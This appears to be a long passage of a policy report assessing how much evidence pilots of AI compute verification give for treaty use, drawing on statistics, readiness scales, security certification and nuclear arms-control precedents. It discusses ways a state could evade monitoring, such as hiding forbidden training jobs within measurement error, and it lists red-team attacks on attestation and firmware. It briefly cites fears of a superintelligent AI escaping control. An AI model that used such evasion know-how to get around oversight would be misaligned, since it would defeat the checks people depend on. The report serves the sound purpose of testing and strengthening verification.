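A similar conclusion follows from a theory of evidence that doesn't use these probabilities. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2019) argues that a claim has not passed a severe test if its defenders did little or nothing that would have refuted it. In an article also titled *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) requires that the data agree with the claim and that the claim would, with high probability, have done worse in the test if it were false.

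The OpenMined pilot meets both requirements for F. Its result agreed with F, and on the illustrative numbers a mechanism that didn't work would have failed 90% of the time. The result also agrees with H, but H could still be false if the mechanism works but a state can beat it. In that case the pilot would still have succeeded 95% of the time, so it had only a 5% chance of producing a result that counted against H.

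Mayo uses swans to show how a weak test can look strong. Suppose a researcher sees one white swan and compares the claim that all swans are black with the claim that 90% of swans are white. The swan disproves the first claim, so the comparison favors the second by an unlimited margin. But one white swan hardly rules out that 30% of swans are white, or 60%. The 90% claim looks strong only because the researcher compared it with a single bad alternative.

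People can make the same mistake with pilots. If an analyst compares only "this would catch a cheating state" and "this does not work", a success is 9.5 times as probable under the first claim as under the second. But the analyst has left out a third claim, "this works among partners and fails against a state", under which a success is just as probable as under the first. Harack's Lawfare article cites the OpenMined pilot and discusses this third claim only several paragraphs later.

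Mayo would not accept the calculation with P(F) and P(H), because she wants to measure how thoroughly a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. She also disagrees with many Bayesians, who update probabilities as in the table above, about whether the way researchers ran a test should still matter once they have the data. The dispute makes little difference for one success with a willing operator, because the pilot isn't much evidence for H under either approach.

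Both approaches give a reason to ask how many attempts came before the published one. Suppose a faulty mechanism has a 10% chance of appearing to work on each attempt, and the organizers make ten independent attempts. The chance of at least one apparent success is then

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Someone who started with P(F) at 0.5 and heard only that an attempt had succeeded should put H at about 24%, not 36%. Trask and colleagues do not report whether any earlier attempts failed. Publishing the number of failed attempts would be easy for the organizers of a pilot and would make a success easier to interpret.

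### Planted violations

A test can raise P(H given F) only if somebody in it cheats. The organizers can have a red team hide forbidden jobs among permitted ones, without telling the verifier which are which. Even if the verifier catches every planted violation, its true miss rate could still be above zero. For example, a verifier that misses 2% of violations has a 30% chance of catching 60 in a row.

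Medical researchers face the same problem when nobody in a small trial suffers a particular side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the highest rate that is still consistent with seeing no events. With q as the miss rate, the chance of catching all m violations is (1 − q)^m. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

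(1 − q)^m = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

The 3 in 3/m comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. If the verifier catches all of 60 planted violations, the miss rate is below about 5%, and if it catches all of 300, the miss rate is below about 1%. The approximation is meant for samples larger than about 30. For ten violations, the exact formula gives a bound of 26%, while 3/m gives 30%.

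A pilot with no cheating has m = 0, so the miss rate could be anything up to 100%. It would be true to report that no violation went undetected in the OpenMined pilot, but only because there were none to detect. Carter and Woolson repeat an older warning about diagnostic tests that, even when a study includes real cases, missing none of them can create unreasonable optimism if the sample is small.

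The bound applies only to the kind of cheating that the red team planted. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. In a verification test, the equivalent question is how well the red team hid its violations. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which describes the rule's use in drug regulation, says that it also applies to subgroups. If a red team divides 300 violations equally among six methods of cheating, each method has only 50, and the bound for each is about 6%. There is no bound for a seventh method. A state could study the published tests and choose a method that they left out, whereas a side effect doesn't change in response to a drug trial.

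The quality of the attacks therefore matters more than their number. Suppose, again for illustration, that a mechanism able to catch a state would pass the red team's test with probability 0.9, and that a mechanism a state could beat would pass with probability 0.2. A pass would then raise P(H given F) from 0.4 to

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75

This is far above the maximum that cooperative pilots can reach. But if the attacks were so easy to spot that both mechanisms would pass with probability 0.9, a pass would leave the figure at 0.4, even after 300 planted violations.

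A treaty might also need fewer planted violations than these numbers suggest. In Cankaya's model, a detection probability just above 10% could deter a state if the penalty were heavy enough. Catching two out of two realistic violations would show, with 95% confidence, that a verifier detects at least 22% of such violations. Two hard tests could then be worth more than hundreds of easy ones, provided the penalty would be that heavy.

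The organizers should include honest jobs too, because a verifier that accuses everyone will catch every cheat. By the same rule, 300 honest jobs without a false alarm would put the false-alarm rate below about 1%. None of the cloud pilots included a test like this.

### Technology readiness and the "relevant environment"

Many government engineers judge how much a successful demonstration proves by using technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9 that grew out of work at NASA in the 1970s. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), from the audit office of the US Congress, describes how to apply it. At level 4, a component works in a laboratory. At level 5, it works in a "relevant environment", and at level 6, a prototype of the system does. Level 7 requires a prototype to work in the environment where people will use it, and level 9 requires the finished system to have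 succeeded in real missions.

The ratings therefore depend heavily on what counts as a relevant environment. GAO defines a relevant environment as one that simulates the "most important and most stressing aspects" of real use. For information technology, GAO includes the nature of the cyber adversary and the methods of attack. Under a treaty, the most stressing aspect would surely be an operator who wants to cheat.

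A technology's rating can also fall when its use changes. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion* covers "heritage" systems, which have already been proven elsewhere. If both the design around such a system and its environment have changed, the system initially drops from level 9 to level 5. Engineers may raise it to 6 or 7 if they find that the new conditions are close enough to the old ones. An enclave that has served cloud customers for years would be a heritage system in a treaty.

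Neither agency has rated the OpenMined pilot, and experienced assessors might differ by a level. For evaluations between willing partners, level 5 or 6 seems fair. The prototype ran on a commercial cloud with staff from two real organizations, but it used public stand-ins, so no real secrets were at risk. For treaty verification, the enclave would get a provisional 5 under NASA's rule, but a 4 fits GAO's definition better because the test environment had no adversary. GAO also expects enough repetitions for statistically significant results, and Trask and colleagues report the timings of a single run.

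The rating for a complete verification system would be lower still. Under NASA's rule, a system is only as ready as its least ready part. Nobody has a settled design for detecting undeclared computing, so a treaty system that had to detect it would probably be at level 2 or 3, whatever the enclave's rating.

Supporters have a good reply to part of this. Nobody can test a treaty system under a real treaty before the treaty exists, so demanding level 7 in advance would be unfair. GAO accepts level 6 for spacecraft equipment because engineers often can't test it in space before launch. But level 6 still requires a relevant environment, which for spacecraft means a ground test that reproduces the harshest conditions the equipment will face. The equivalent for a treaty would be a test against a simulated adversary with serious resources.

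Organizers can also interpret the scale generously. A presentation from INCOSE (2026), the professional society for systems engineers, lists "tailoring" of the relevant environment among the problems at higher levels and says that anything rated 6 or above generally avoids scrutiny. An organizer who defined the relevant environment as a cloud with a cooperative owner could give an enclave a 6, and officials might then stop asking about hostile owners.

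Familiarity can produce the same result without any intent to mislead. In 2002 GAO found that the US Army had overestimated the maturity of the technologies in its Crusader artillery system. The Defense Department thought the Army had failed to identify all of the critical technologies partly because it had long experience with some of them. Enclaves are familiar too, but a treaty would use them in a new way.

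### Ratings by attacker

Security evaluators deal with adversaries more directly. Common Criteria is an international standard under which independent laboratories examine products such as smartcards and operating systems. Common Criteria (2022) defines seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which differ in how much of the design the laboratory examines and how capable an attacker the product must withstand.

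Evaluators estimate an attacker's capability by scoring attacks. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists factors such as the time an attack takes, the expertise it needs, and the attacker's knowledge of the product and access to it. Evaluators add up points for each factor, so an attack that takes a specialist months and requires secret design documents scores much higher than one a student could copy from the internet. ETSI's *Methods and Protocols for Security* (2025), from a European standards body, maps the scores to the vulnerability tests at each level.

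| Level | Attacker the product must withstand | Score of the attacks that may still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 to EAL3 | Basic | 10 or more |
| EAL4 | Enhanced-Basic | 14 or more |
| EAL5 | Moderate | 20 or more |
| EAL6 and EAL7 | High | More than 24 |

The OpenMined pilot most resembles an evaluation at EAL1 ("functionally tested"), the lowest assurance level in Common Criteria. The standard recommends EAL1 where a buyer needs some confidence that a product works correctly but "the threats to security are not viewed as serious". An EAL1 evaluation gives evidence that the product behaves as its documentation describes, and the pilot gave similar evidence about OpenMined's procedure. But EAL1 also requires the evaluator to search for publicly known vulnerabilities and attempt to penetrate the product. Trask and colleagues report neither, so the pilot would not meet EAL1. The pilot had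 a different purpose, and the chips used in it could earn their own ratings in a separate evaluation.

The standard has already covered enclaves in phones. GlobalPlatform, an industry group, got a set of security requirements for them certified at EAL2+, with an attack level defined specially for enclaves. According to Global Security Mag's *The GlobalPlatform Trusted Execution Environment Protection Profile is Officially Certified*, the requirements focus on weaknesses that attackers could exploit widely through software. That suits phones, where the main danger is one program that attacks millions of devices. A state under a treaty would want to defeat particular machines in its own buildings, and could open them to do so.

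A certificate also gives no assurance about attacks well above its level. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from the Swedish certification body, explains that an evaluation against Basic attackers would not cover attacks that need Moderate or greater capability. A product could therefore pass even if a well-equipped laboratory could break it.

A top rating would be much better evidence for H than any cooperative pilot, but it might not be enough. The standard rates attacks that score above 24 as "Beyond High" and doesn't require even an EAL7 product to withstand them. A state that held the chips for years could plausibly mount such attacks.

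Ratings also go out of date. ETSI warns that attackers refine and share their methods, so a system that resists High attackers when it goes on sale may later resist only Basic ones. A treaty meant to last ten years would need new evaluations throughout. Each would have to account for where the chip was, because ETSI notes that a component's security depends on its placement as well as on the attacker. An H100 that passed in Microsoft's data center could fail in one that belonged to the state under inspection.

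## What joint experiments contributed to nuclear arms control

American and Soviet weapons scientists faced a similar problem in the 1980s. Instruments that worked at home also had to work at a test site the rival controlled. In 1988 each country let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions, and in 1990 they ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974.

People who want AI verification often appeal to this history. Amodo credits verification technology with "extraordinary international coordination on nuclear development". The Center for Humane Technology goes further, arguing that nuclear agreements were largely due to technology. Sceptics can reply that the governments had already decided to cooperate and that the experiments only settled the details. The history supports the case for AI pilots only if joint tests achieved something that political will alone could not have, and only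 if the pilots resemble those tests.

### Each side measures the other's explosion

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal, and the nuclear powers continued them intensively. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a participant's memoir, describes the Moscow talks on limiting the yield, or explosive energy, of these tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited weapons tests to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. A dispute over how to verify the limit then delayed ratification.

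Seismologists can estimate yield from far away with a formula of this kind:

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

Here m is the magnitude of the seismic waves and Y is the yield in kilotons. The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield, and a depends on the rock. Waves from the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, weakened less as they traveled than waves from Nevada, so an analyst who used the Nevada value of a would overestimate Soviet yields. If b is 0.75, an error of 0.3 in a multiplies the estimate by 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, which would make a legal 100-kiloton test look like an illegal 250-kiloton one.

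The United States preferred CORRTEX, a method that measures the explosion from close by. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the nuclear device. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and electronics at the surface record how quickly it shortens. A larger explosion crushes it faster. Measuring this close avoids most of the uncertainty about distant rock, but foreigners have to install equipment beside a nuclear device, and that equipment might also pick up something about the device's design.

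Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, they decided to settle the argument by trying each other's methods. The United States hosted the first explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with Soviet scientists and a Soviet instrument trailer at the site. The Soviet Union hosted the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both sides measured the yield of each explosion.

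Neither host tried to disguise its yield, so the experiment was a cooperative demonstration, like the AI pilots. But the participants were rivals, and each worked on the other's territory. They learned whether a rival would admit their equipment and let them use it beside a weapon. The AI pilots so far have been between friendly parties, so they have not tested whether rivals would allow such access.

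The experiment also produced knowledge that later cheating could not undo. Once the Americans had measured a Soviet explosion at close range, they could compare the result with seismic readings of the same explosion and correct their value of a. The correction would still apply to a later test that the Soviet Union wanted to disguise, because it depends on the rock at Semipalatinsk and not on the host's intentions. A successful attestation by a willing operator does not carry over in this way to an unwilling operator, who may have altered the chip.

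On the day of the first explosion, the White House described the experiment as a way to ease agreement on verifying the 1974 treaty (Reagan Library, 1988). In its statement on the second, it called CORRTEX effective and nonintrusive and said the results "should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use" (Reagan Library, 1988). The White House was promoting its preferred method in a negotiation, so its verdict is weak evidence about CORRTEX. A protocol signed in June 1990 is better evidence that the Soviet Union found the method tolerable, because it allowed measurements of this type for larger tests. It also allowed seismic monitoring inside the host country.

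The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the experiment's success with the treaty's ratification on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October. The experiment therefore helped produce verification that rivals accepted, but after ratification there were no Soviet violations to detect.

Some participants valued the personal contact more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists". Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, called the experiments key to all later collaborations between the laboratories. This supports the argument that pilots build habits of cooperation, though in this case the habits formed between the rivals themselves.

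An unofficial project had come first, run by an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In September 1987, fourteen American scientists went to the Semipalatinsk region and set off three large chemical explosions with Soviet colleagues. The project is perhaps the closest nuclear precedent for a nonprofit like OpenMined, except that OpenMined has not yet worked inside a rival state.

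### Two decades of seismology before a test ban

The 1988 experiment helped complete a treaty that both countries had already signed. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body of seismologists, began its work in 1976, when no comprehensive test ban was expected soon. It held large trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995. In these trials, dozens of countries pooled their stations' recordings of earthquakes and explosions. The group included scientists from both Cold War blocs, and during the second trial Moscow and Washington each hosted one of the four data centers.

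Daley writes that the group spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He presents this as evidence that shared technical testing can come before political agreement. Of the four cases, this one is the best for people who want to build AI verification now, because the experts started long before governments were ready to negotiate.

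The trials tested whether the network could detect, locate and share signals, which did not require a state to try to muffle an explosion. Trusting the equipment was also easier than it is with AI chips. A country could interfere with a seismometer on its own soil, but instruments in other countries would record the same waves, and the records would not match. An enclave's report cannot be checked against independent records like this unless the verifier adds taps or sensors of its own.

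The treaty has still not entered into force. The encyclopedia article *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* lists nine states that must ratify it first, including the United States, China and Russia. The monitoring network operates anyway, and the Stimson Center notes that it has identified North Korea's nuclear tests. This shows that the network can detect explosions in a country that gives it no help. However, North Korea announced those tests, so they are much weaker evidence that the network could detect a test that a state tried to conceal.

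### A mock bomb in Norway

In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began to study whether inspectors from a state without such weapons could confirm that another state had dismantled a warhead, without learning how to make one. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes the main exercise, held in Norway in June 2009.

Britain and Norway swapped roles so that no real weapon secrets were at risk. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear state giving up its last ten "Odin" bombs, and British inspectors played "Luvania", a state without nuclear weapons. The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive material that cannot make a nuclear explosion. Torland took the bomb apart over several days and showed the inspectors sealed containers at agreed points. The inspectors had to establish a chain of custody, meaning continuous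 evidence that the object in the last container had come from the original bomb.

The inspectors used seals, cameras and radiation monitors to check that nobody had removed or added material. They also checked the rooms for hidden radioactive sources, which took a long time. The host took the inspectors' phones and watches, had them simulate a change of clothes, and searched them with a metal detector. It gave them numbered notepads and read every note before releasing it.

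The teams tested an information barrier, a device that takes a secret measurement and reveals only whether the object passes. A detector recorded the energies of gamma rays from a container, and software compared them with those expected from the declared material. The device showed a green light if the material was present and a red light if it was absent or there was too little of it. It then deleted the data. An enclave that returns only a model's test score serves a similar purpose.

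The device might leak a secret to the inspectors, or the host might have rigged it to show green, so the British and Norwegian engineers designed it together from ordinary electronic modules. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, and they could then examine the removed one.

Random selection can make this a strong check. Suppose the host supplies ten copies of a module and has rigged one. The inspectors randomly choose one copy to use and take the other nine apart. The rigged copy has only a 10% chance of ending up in the device, and otherwise the inspectors can find it. This works only if taking a module apart would reveal the rigging, which is doubtful for advanced chips if someone can alter them during manufacture almost without trace. A cheating host would also have good reason to rig the data-processing module, which inspectors might not be allowed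 to examine after use because it had handled the secret measurement.

The exercise mostly did not test whether the host's equipment could be trusted. The host supplied all the equipment for the high-security area, and nobody authenticated it, although separate work on the information barrier covered some of the same issues. Both prototypes worked, but a rigged one could have produced the same green light. Trask and colleagues likewise left attestation out of their 2024 pilot.

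In 2010 the countries swapped roles, and Britain hosted a visit that focused more on how safety and security rules affect verification, according to Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA, 2016). *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (UK-Norway Initiative, 2012) reports on that exercise. A publication with the same title, by Norway and the United Kingdom, describes later work on a barrier for plutonium, which checks whether the ratio of two forms of the metal is above an agreed threshold. No disarmament treaty followed, but the work led to wider cooperation. NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, mentions a 2017 exercise by a four-country partnership at a British air base. The work produced better equipment, trained people and more participants, which are results one could reasonably expect from a friendly pilot.

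An exercise between allies can also expose weaknesses. The United States and Britain practised monitoring the dismantlement of a warhead in 2010 and 2011. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the exercise showed that participants' confidence in the process could easily be disrupted. Rivals would probably find that confidence even harder to maintain than these two close allies did.

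A joint exercise can include attempts to cheat. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) describes a 1967 American exercise, Field Test 34, that did. The organizers varied the evasion, the inspectors' access and the size of the teams. They counted how often the inspectors correctly judged whether a weapon was genuine and how many classified items the inspectors saw. Field Test 34 had no foreign participants, but it measured both detection and the loss of secrets, which neither the Norwegian exercise nor the AI pilots did.

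### Rivals who built the tools and signed nothing

Mikhailov had become Russia's minister of atomic energy by 1996, when Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency began the Trilateral Initiative. The two countries were considering placing material from dismantled weapons under the agency's inspection. The agency's inspectors normally measure nuclear material directly, but direct measurements of weapon parts could reveal how the weapons were designed.

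The three parties therefore developed information barriers of their own, devices that would examine a sealed container and report only whether its contents had agreed properties, such as weapons-grade plutonium above a certain mass. American and Russian laboratories built and demonstrated prototypes. Real rivals took part, as in 1988, and the host would have possessed the material under inspection. The demonstrations did not include a host trying to pass off a fake.

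The equipment was especially hard to trust because three parties had to accept it. The country that owned the material had to be sure that the device would not reveal secrets, and the agency had to be sure that its green light was genuine. The parties also drafted a model agreement for the inspections. Political interest faded in both capitals, the initiative ended in 2002, and neither country put the agreement into effect. Of the four cases, this one shows most clearly that a successful joint test need not lead to a treaty, because the technical work had gone well and the states that mattered had taken part.

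The initiative also combined two kinds of verification that AI analysts often confuse. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon distinguish the agency's usual task, checking that a country's civilian program is civilian, from arms control between states. Arms control has no standard form and can rely on very intrusive inspections or, as with the test-ban network, on remote monitoring. A precedent from one kind does not automatically apply to the other, so AI analysts who cite the agency need to explain how it would deal with a rival state's military data centers.

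### Which came first, the experiment or the decision to cooperate

The four cases differ on whether the governments had committed themselves before the technical work began.

| Case | Who hosted | Were the parties rivals? | Was anyone assigned to cheat? | Political position at the start | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Each superpower once | Yes | No | Treaty signed, ratification stalled | Ratification in 1990 |
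| Group of Scientific Experts, from 1976 | Stations in many countries | Both blocs took part | No | No test ban in sight | Treaty in 1996, not yet in force |
| UK-Norway Initiative, from 2007 | Norway, then Britain | No | No | No treaty under negotiation | More exercises, no treaty |
| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | American and Russian laboratories | Yes | No | Both governments supported the work | A draft agreement that neither used |

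The 1988 experiment, the example AI analysts cite most readily, is weak evidence that tests create political will. The James Martin Center describes it as a product of the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. The two governments agreed to it at the Washington summit in December 1987, where they also signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which allowed intrusive inspections. AMC (2026), a research center in Uppsala, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Moscow had therefore accepted foreign inspectors on its soil before CORRTEX arrived at Semipalatinsk.

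Later treaties also suggest that politics matters more than technology. Cliff and colleagues compare three agreements between Washington and Moscow. The 1991 treaty had detailed verification rules, the 2002 treaty had none even though verification technology had not got worse, and the 2010 treaty had strict ones again. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that politics explains better than the weapons do why some treaties are unusually strict or lax for the danger involved. Panda writes that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification were political, at home and abroad.

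The experiments may still have been necessary. The thaw began in 1985, but in 1987 the two sides were still arguing about how to measure yield. Political will was enough to start the experiment but had not settled that dispute. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, claim only that joint work on nuclear verification "facilitated progress on arms control agreements". The evidence supports this better than it supports the Center for Humane Technology's claim that technology was the main cause.

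Supporters also argue that engineers have to prepare verification tools in advance, because political openings for disarmament can appear and close within months (AMC 2025). In the 1988 experiment, only about nine months passed between the Washington summit and the second explosion, partly because the United States had already developed CORRTEX to measure its own tests. A crash program on the scale that Harack and colleagues imagine for AI would take at least a year, and the opening might close before then.

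People need preparation too, because negotiators' skills may decline while arms control is stalled, as *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) from VCDNP, a research center in Vienna, warns. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concluded that enough preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements to a level that nuclear inspectors had managed. He recommends building an incomplete verification system early, so that states could quickly close its gaps once they wanted an agreement. AI pilots could contribute to such a system, though the Trilateral Initiative shows that states may decide not to use it.

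### Three inspections or seven

Even a well-tested system needs a standard for deciding when it is good enough. Daley begins with the negotiations of early 1963. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave the inspecting country a chance to spy. The two governments also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

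A simple calculation shows why science could not choose between three and seven. Suppose the Soviet Union had 100 suspicious seismic events in a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors picked events at random. The chance that three inspections would include at least one secret test is

1 − (90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 27%

Seven inspections would raise the chance to about 53%. These numbers are invented, and real inspectors would start with the most suspicious events. Even with exact numbers, a government would still have to judge whether a 27% chance of exposure was enough to deter Moscow, and whether a 53% chance was worth the extra access for spies.

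Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to make the more general point that technical evidence limits the reasonable choices, because instruments have detection limits, evasion takes resources and false alarms occur at measurable rates. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept and call the result "adequate" verification, so two governments with the same data could reach different answers.

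Supporters and opponents of a treaty can also choose which assumptions to emphasize. A state can weaken the seismic signal of a nuclear test by exploding the device in a large underground cavity, which is called cavity decoupling. The technique was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and on whether other signs would reveal the test. Opponents of a test ban emphasized the assumptions most favorable to a cheater, while supporters emphasized the difficulty of evasion and the consequences of getting caught. Both sides made technical arguments, but neither side's standard for verification followed from the science alone.

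Gallagher is also wary of attempts to take politics out of verification. Cliff and colleagues report her finding that such efforts were sometimes sincere and sometimes a cynical way to strengthen a bargaining position. She argues that without political guidance, technical experts either avoided the central disputes or proposed solutions that policymakers would not support. The AI pilots run a similar risk. Their organizers can show that code review and attestation work between partners, but they cannot decide for the US or Chinese government how large a hidden training run would be acceptable.

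Panda and McKeon warn against setting the standard for verification by the worst imaginable case. They note that governments find worst cases harder to ignore as the possible consequences grow, and that fear of a Soviet first strike never fully disappeared from American planning. They think the corresponding fears in AI are that a superintelligent system will escape control or that an adversary will cross an important threshold first. No verification system could provide certainty against every such danger, so negotiators who demanded it would lose whatever protection an imperfect system could give.

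This advice is good, but it applies less well to AI. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements depended partly on each side accepting that neither could escape the other's weapons. A large enough lead in AI might give one state a lasting advantage, and that state would have little reason to accept monitoring. Under those conditions, worrying about a single undetected violation is not necessarily paranoid. Daley also acknowledges that a verification system cannot create a shared interest in restraint where the two states have none.

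A weak test is still a problem even if adequacy is a political judgment. The 1963 negotiators knew that seismology could not always identify an explosion, but politicians who relied on the AI pilots would not know how large a risk they were accepting. The pilots' critics would need to say what detection rate would satisfy them, since otherwise no result could change their minds.

### Proposals for joint AI tests

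Panda and McKeon propose an expert verification exchange to connect the two groups of specialists, and they urge technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. AI researchers could learn from people who know how to turn an agreed measurement into a workable treaty rule, including the tedious work on definitions and procedures. The exchange would help with adequacy and negotiation, but it would produce no new evidence about whether a chip can withstand attacks by its owner.

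Daley proposes joint tests that could produce such evidence. Government agencies, AI laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists would examine what each verification system can detect, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. The tests would take place before governments commit to fixed positions. Daley takes the Group of Scientific Experts as a model but thinks two decades is too long for AI, and so suggests short cycles of testing that participants can revise as the technology changes. The first tests could be unofficial, or each country could run its own in parallel.

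Parallel tests would be easier to arrange, but they would omit the most valuable part of the 1988 experiment. If American engineers test a system in an American data center while Chinese engineers do the same in China, neither side learns whether the other would admit its equipment. IFP's proposal to use the official US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures could eventually lead to visits in both directions. Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust.

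Bucknall and colleagues find verification research well suited to cooperation between rivals, compared with other areas of AI safety. They examine whether joint work could advance dangerous AI, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm. They mention the danger of a back door in jointly developed infrastructure. In 1988 the visiting scientists reduced the equivalent danger by bringing their own instruments. In an AI version, each state could install its own taps and power meters in a data center on the other's soil, after the host had checked them for hidden transmitters. The host could declare everything it computed in the first few runs, as the two superpowers did with their explosions, and hide a forbidden job among the declared ones in later runs.

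## Pilots tested by independent red teams

A joint test between rivals would require someone to play the cheat and hide a forbidden job among permitted ones. A pilot can give that role to a red team without waiting for two governments to agree. Supporters hope that a system that survives such attacks will be much closer to use in a treaty. Sceptics can reply that hired attackers have only a fraction of a state's resources and nothing to gain from a secret lead in AI.

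### Sixteen GPUs in a European institute

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the most developed plan for such a test. Lucid, a start-up, is installing verification equipment at a government-funded research institute that runs computing clusters for domestic users. The first version covers two servers with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each, and the project is due to last 18 months. The servers will keep doing the institute's ordinary work, so the equipment has to handle real jobs and faults.

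The equipment is meant to verify three claims about the servers.

| Claim | Evidence | Acceptance target |
|---|---|---|
| Where the computing runs | A security module that starts before the server does, checks its firmware and gives it a fixed identity | Detect an unauthorized move of the GPUs |
| How it is used | A signed list of jobs, compared with power readings and network statistics | Estimate computing from power with an error of at most 10%; detect network traffic above agreed limits |
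| Which model is loaded | Attestations from enclaves in the processors and GPUs | None specific to this claim |

A separate computer inside the cluster compares all this evidence with the declared jobs and issues a signed receipt. A hash links each receipt to the one before it, so nobody can later remove one unnoticed. The system records statistics about the network traffic but not its contents. An operator who declared ordinary use while training a model would have to make the job list, the power readings and the traffic statistics agree. Lucid wants these overlapping checks so that the system does not depend on a single root of trust.

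Lucid builds and repairs the equipment. The institute controls the attacks and writes the test plan, which Lucid does not see in advance. A builder who knew the plan could strengthen only the parts due to be attacked, and a pass would then be poor evidence that the other parts were secure. Before testing starts, the two sides also agree on how to publish the results, and Lucid promises to include the failures. If they keep to this, readers will know how many failed attempts came before a published success. The attackers will try to alter firmware, forge attestations, falsify power readings, move data out unnoticed and tamper with the hardware.

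The institute runs the cluster, so the organization in charge of the attacks also holds the machines. This is much closer to the situation under a treaty than the cloud pilots were, because Microsoft and Google held the machines in those pilots and wanted the enclaves to work.

The acceptance targets are less demanding than the test plan. An error of 10% is far too large to reveal the hidden 1% of capacity in Gloria Z's example. In that data center of 10,000 GPUs, a 10% error corresponds to 10^18 operations a second, and

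10^24 / 10^18 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

An operator could therefore reach the strict threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty in under twelve days, if the error always ran in its favor and no other evidence exposed the job. Power readings of this accuracy might support other checks, but on their own they could not account for a data center's computing.

The target for moved GPUs does not specify a number of trials. Detecting a single move would meet it, but by the exact form of the 3/m rule, the miss rate could still be as high as 95%. A fourth target is to fix every flaw rated High or Critical that the tests find. The value of that target depends on the attackers' skill, since Lucid would have nothing to fix if a weak team found no serious flaws.

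Lucid does not claim that success would settle the treaty question. It calls the system "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and says that scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips is an unsolved problem. The system also can't detect computing on machines that nobody declared or fitted with the equipment. Lucid expects to measure and limit, but not eliminate, information leaks through side channels such as timing.

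No results from the testbed had turned up by early December 2026. Lucid was only starting the project when it described these plans, so the lack of results doesn't suggest a problem. For now, the testbed is evidence of how a builder intends to have its equipment tested, but not of whether the equipment can withstand an attack.

### Amodo's rack and its grades for the field

Amodo is working on a different kind of evidence, using a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that combines network taps with DiFR, a method Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025 for checking a model's answers by recomputing them. DiFR addresses the problem that an honest operator may get two different answers when running the same model on the same question twice.

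One cause is deliberate. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the software then picks one partly at random. The other cause is rounding. As *AViD Workshop 2026* explains, GPUs can get slightly different results if they add the same numbers in a different order. DiFR removes the first cause by fixing the random choice in advance. The software picks the token i with the largest value of

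log pᵢ + gᵢ

where pᵢ is the token's probability and gᵢ is a random number generated from a seed that the prover and verifier share. When the verifier repeats the computation, it uses the same random numbers. Rounding changes the probabilities only slightly, so the same token nearly always wins. A different model would change them much more, and over a long answer the mismatches would add up.

This makes recomputation practical on ordinary hardware, but the verifier has to tolerate a few mismatches, and a cheating operator could hide something within that tolerance. Red teams would need to find out how much could be hidden.

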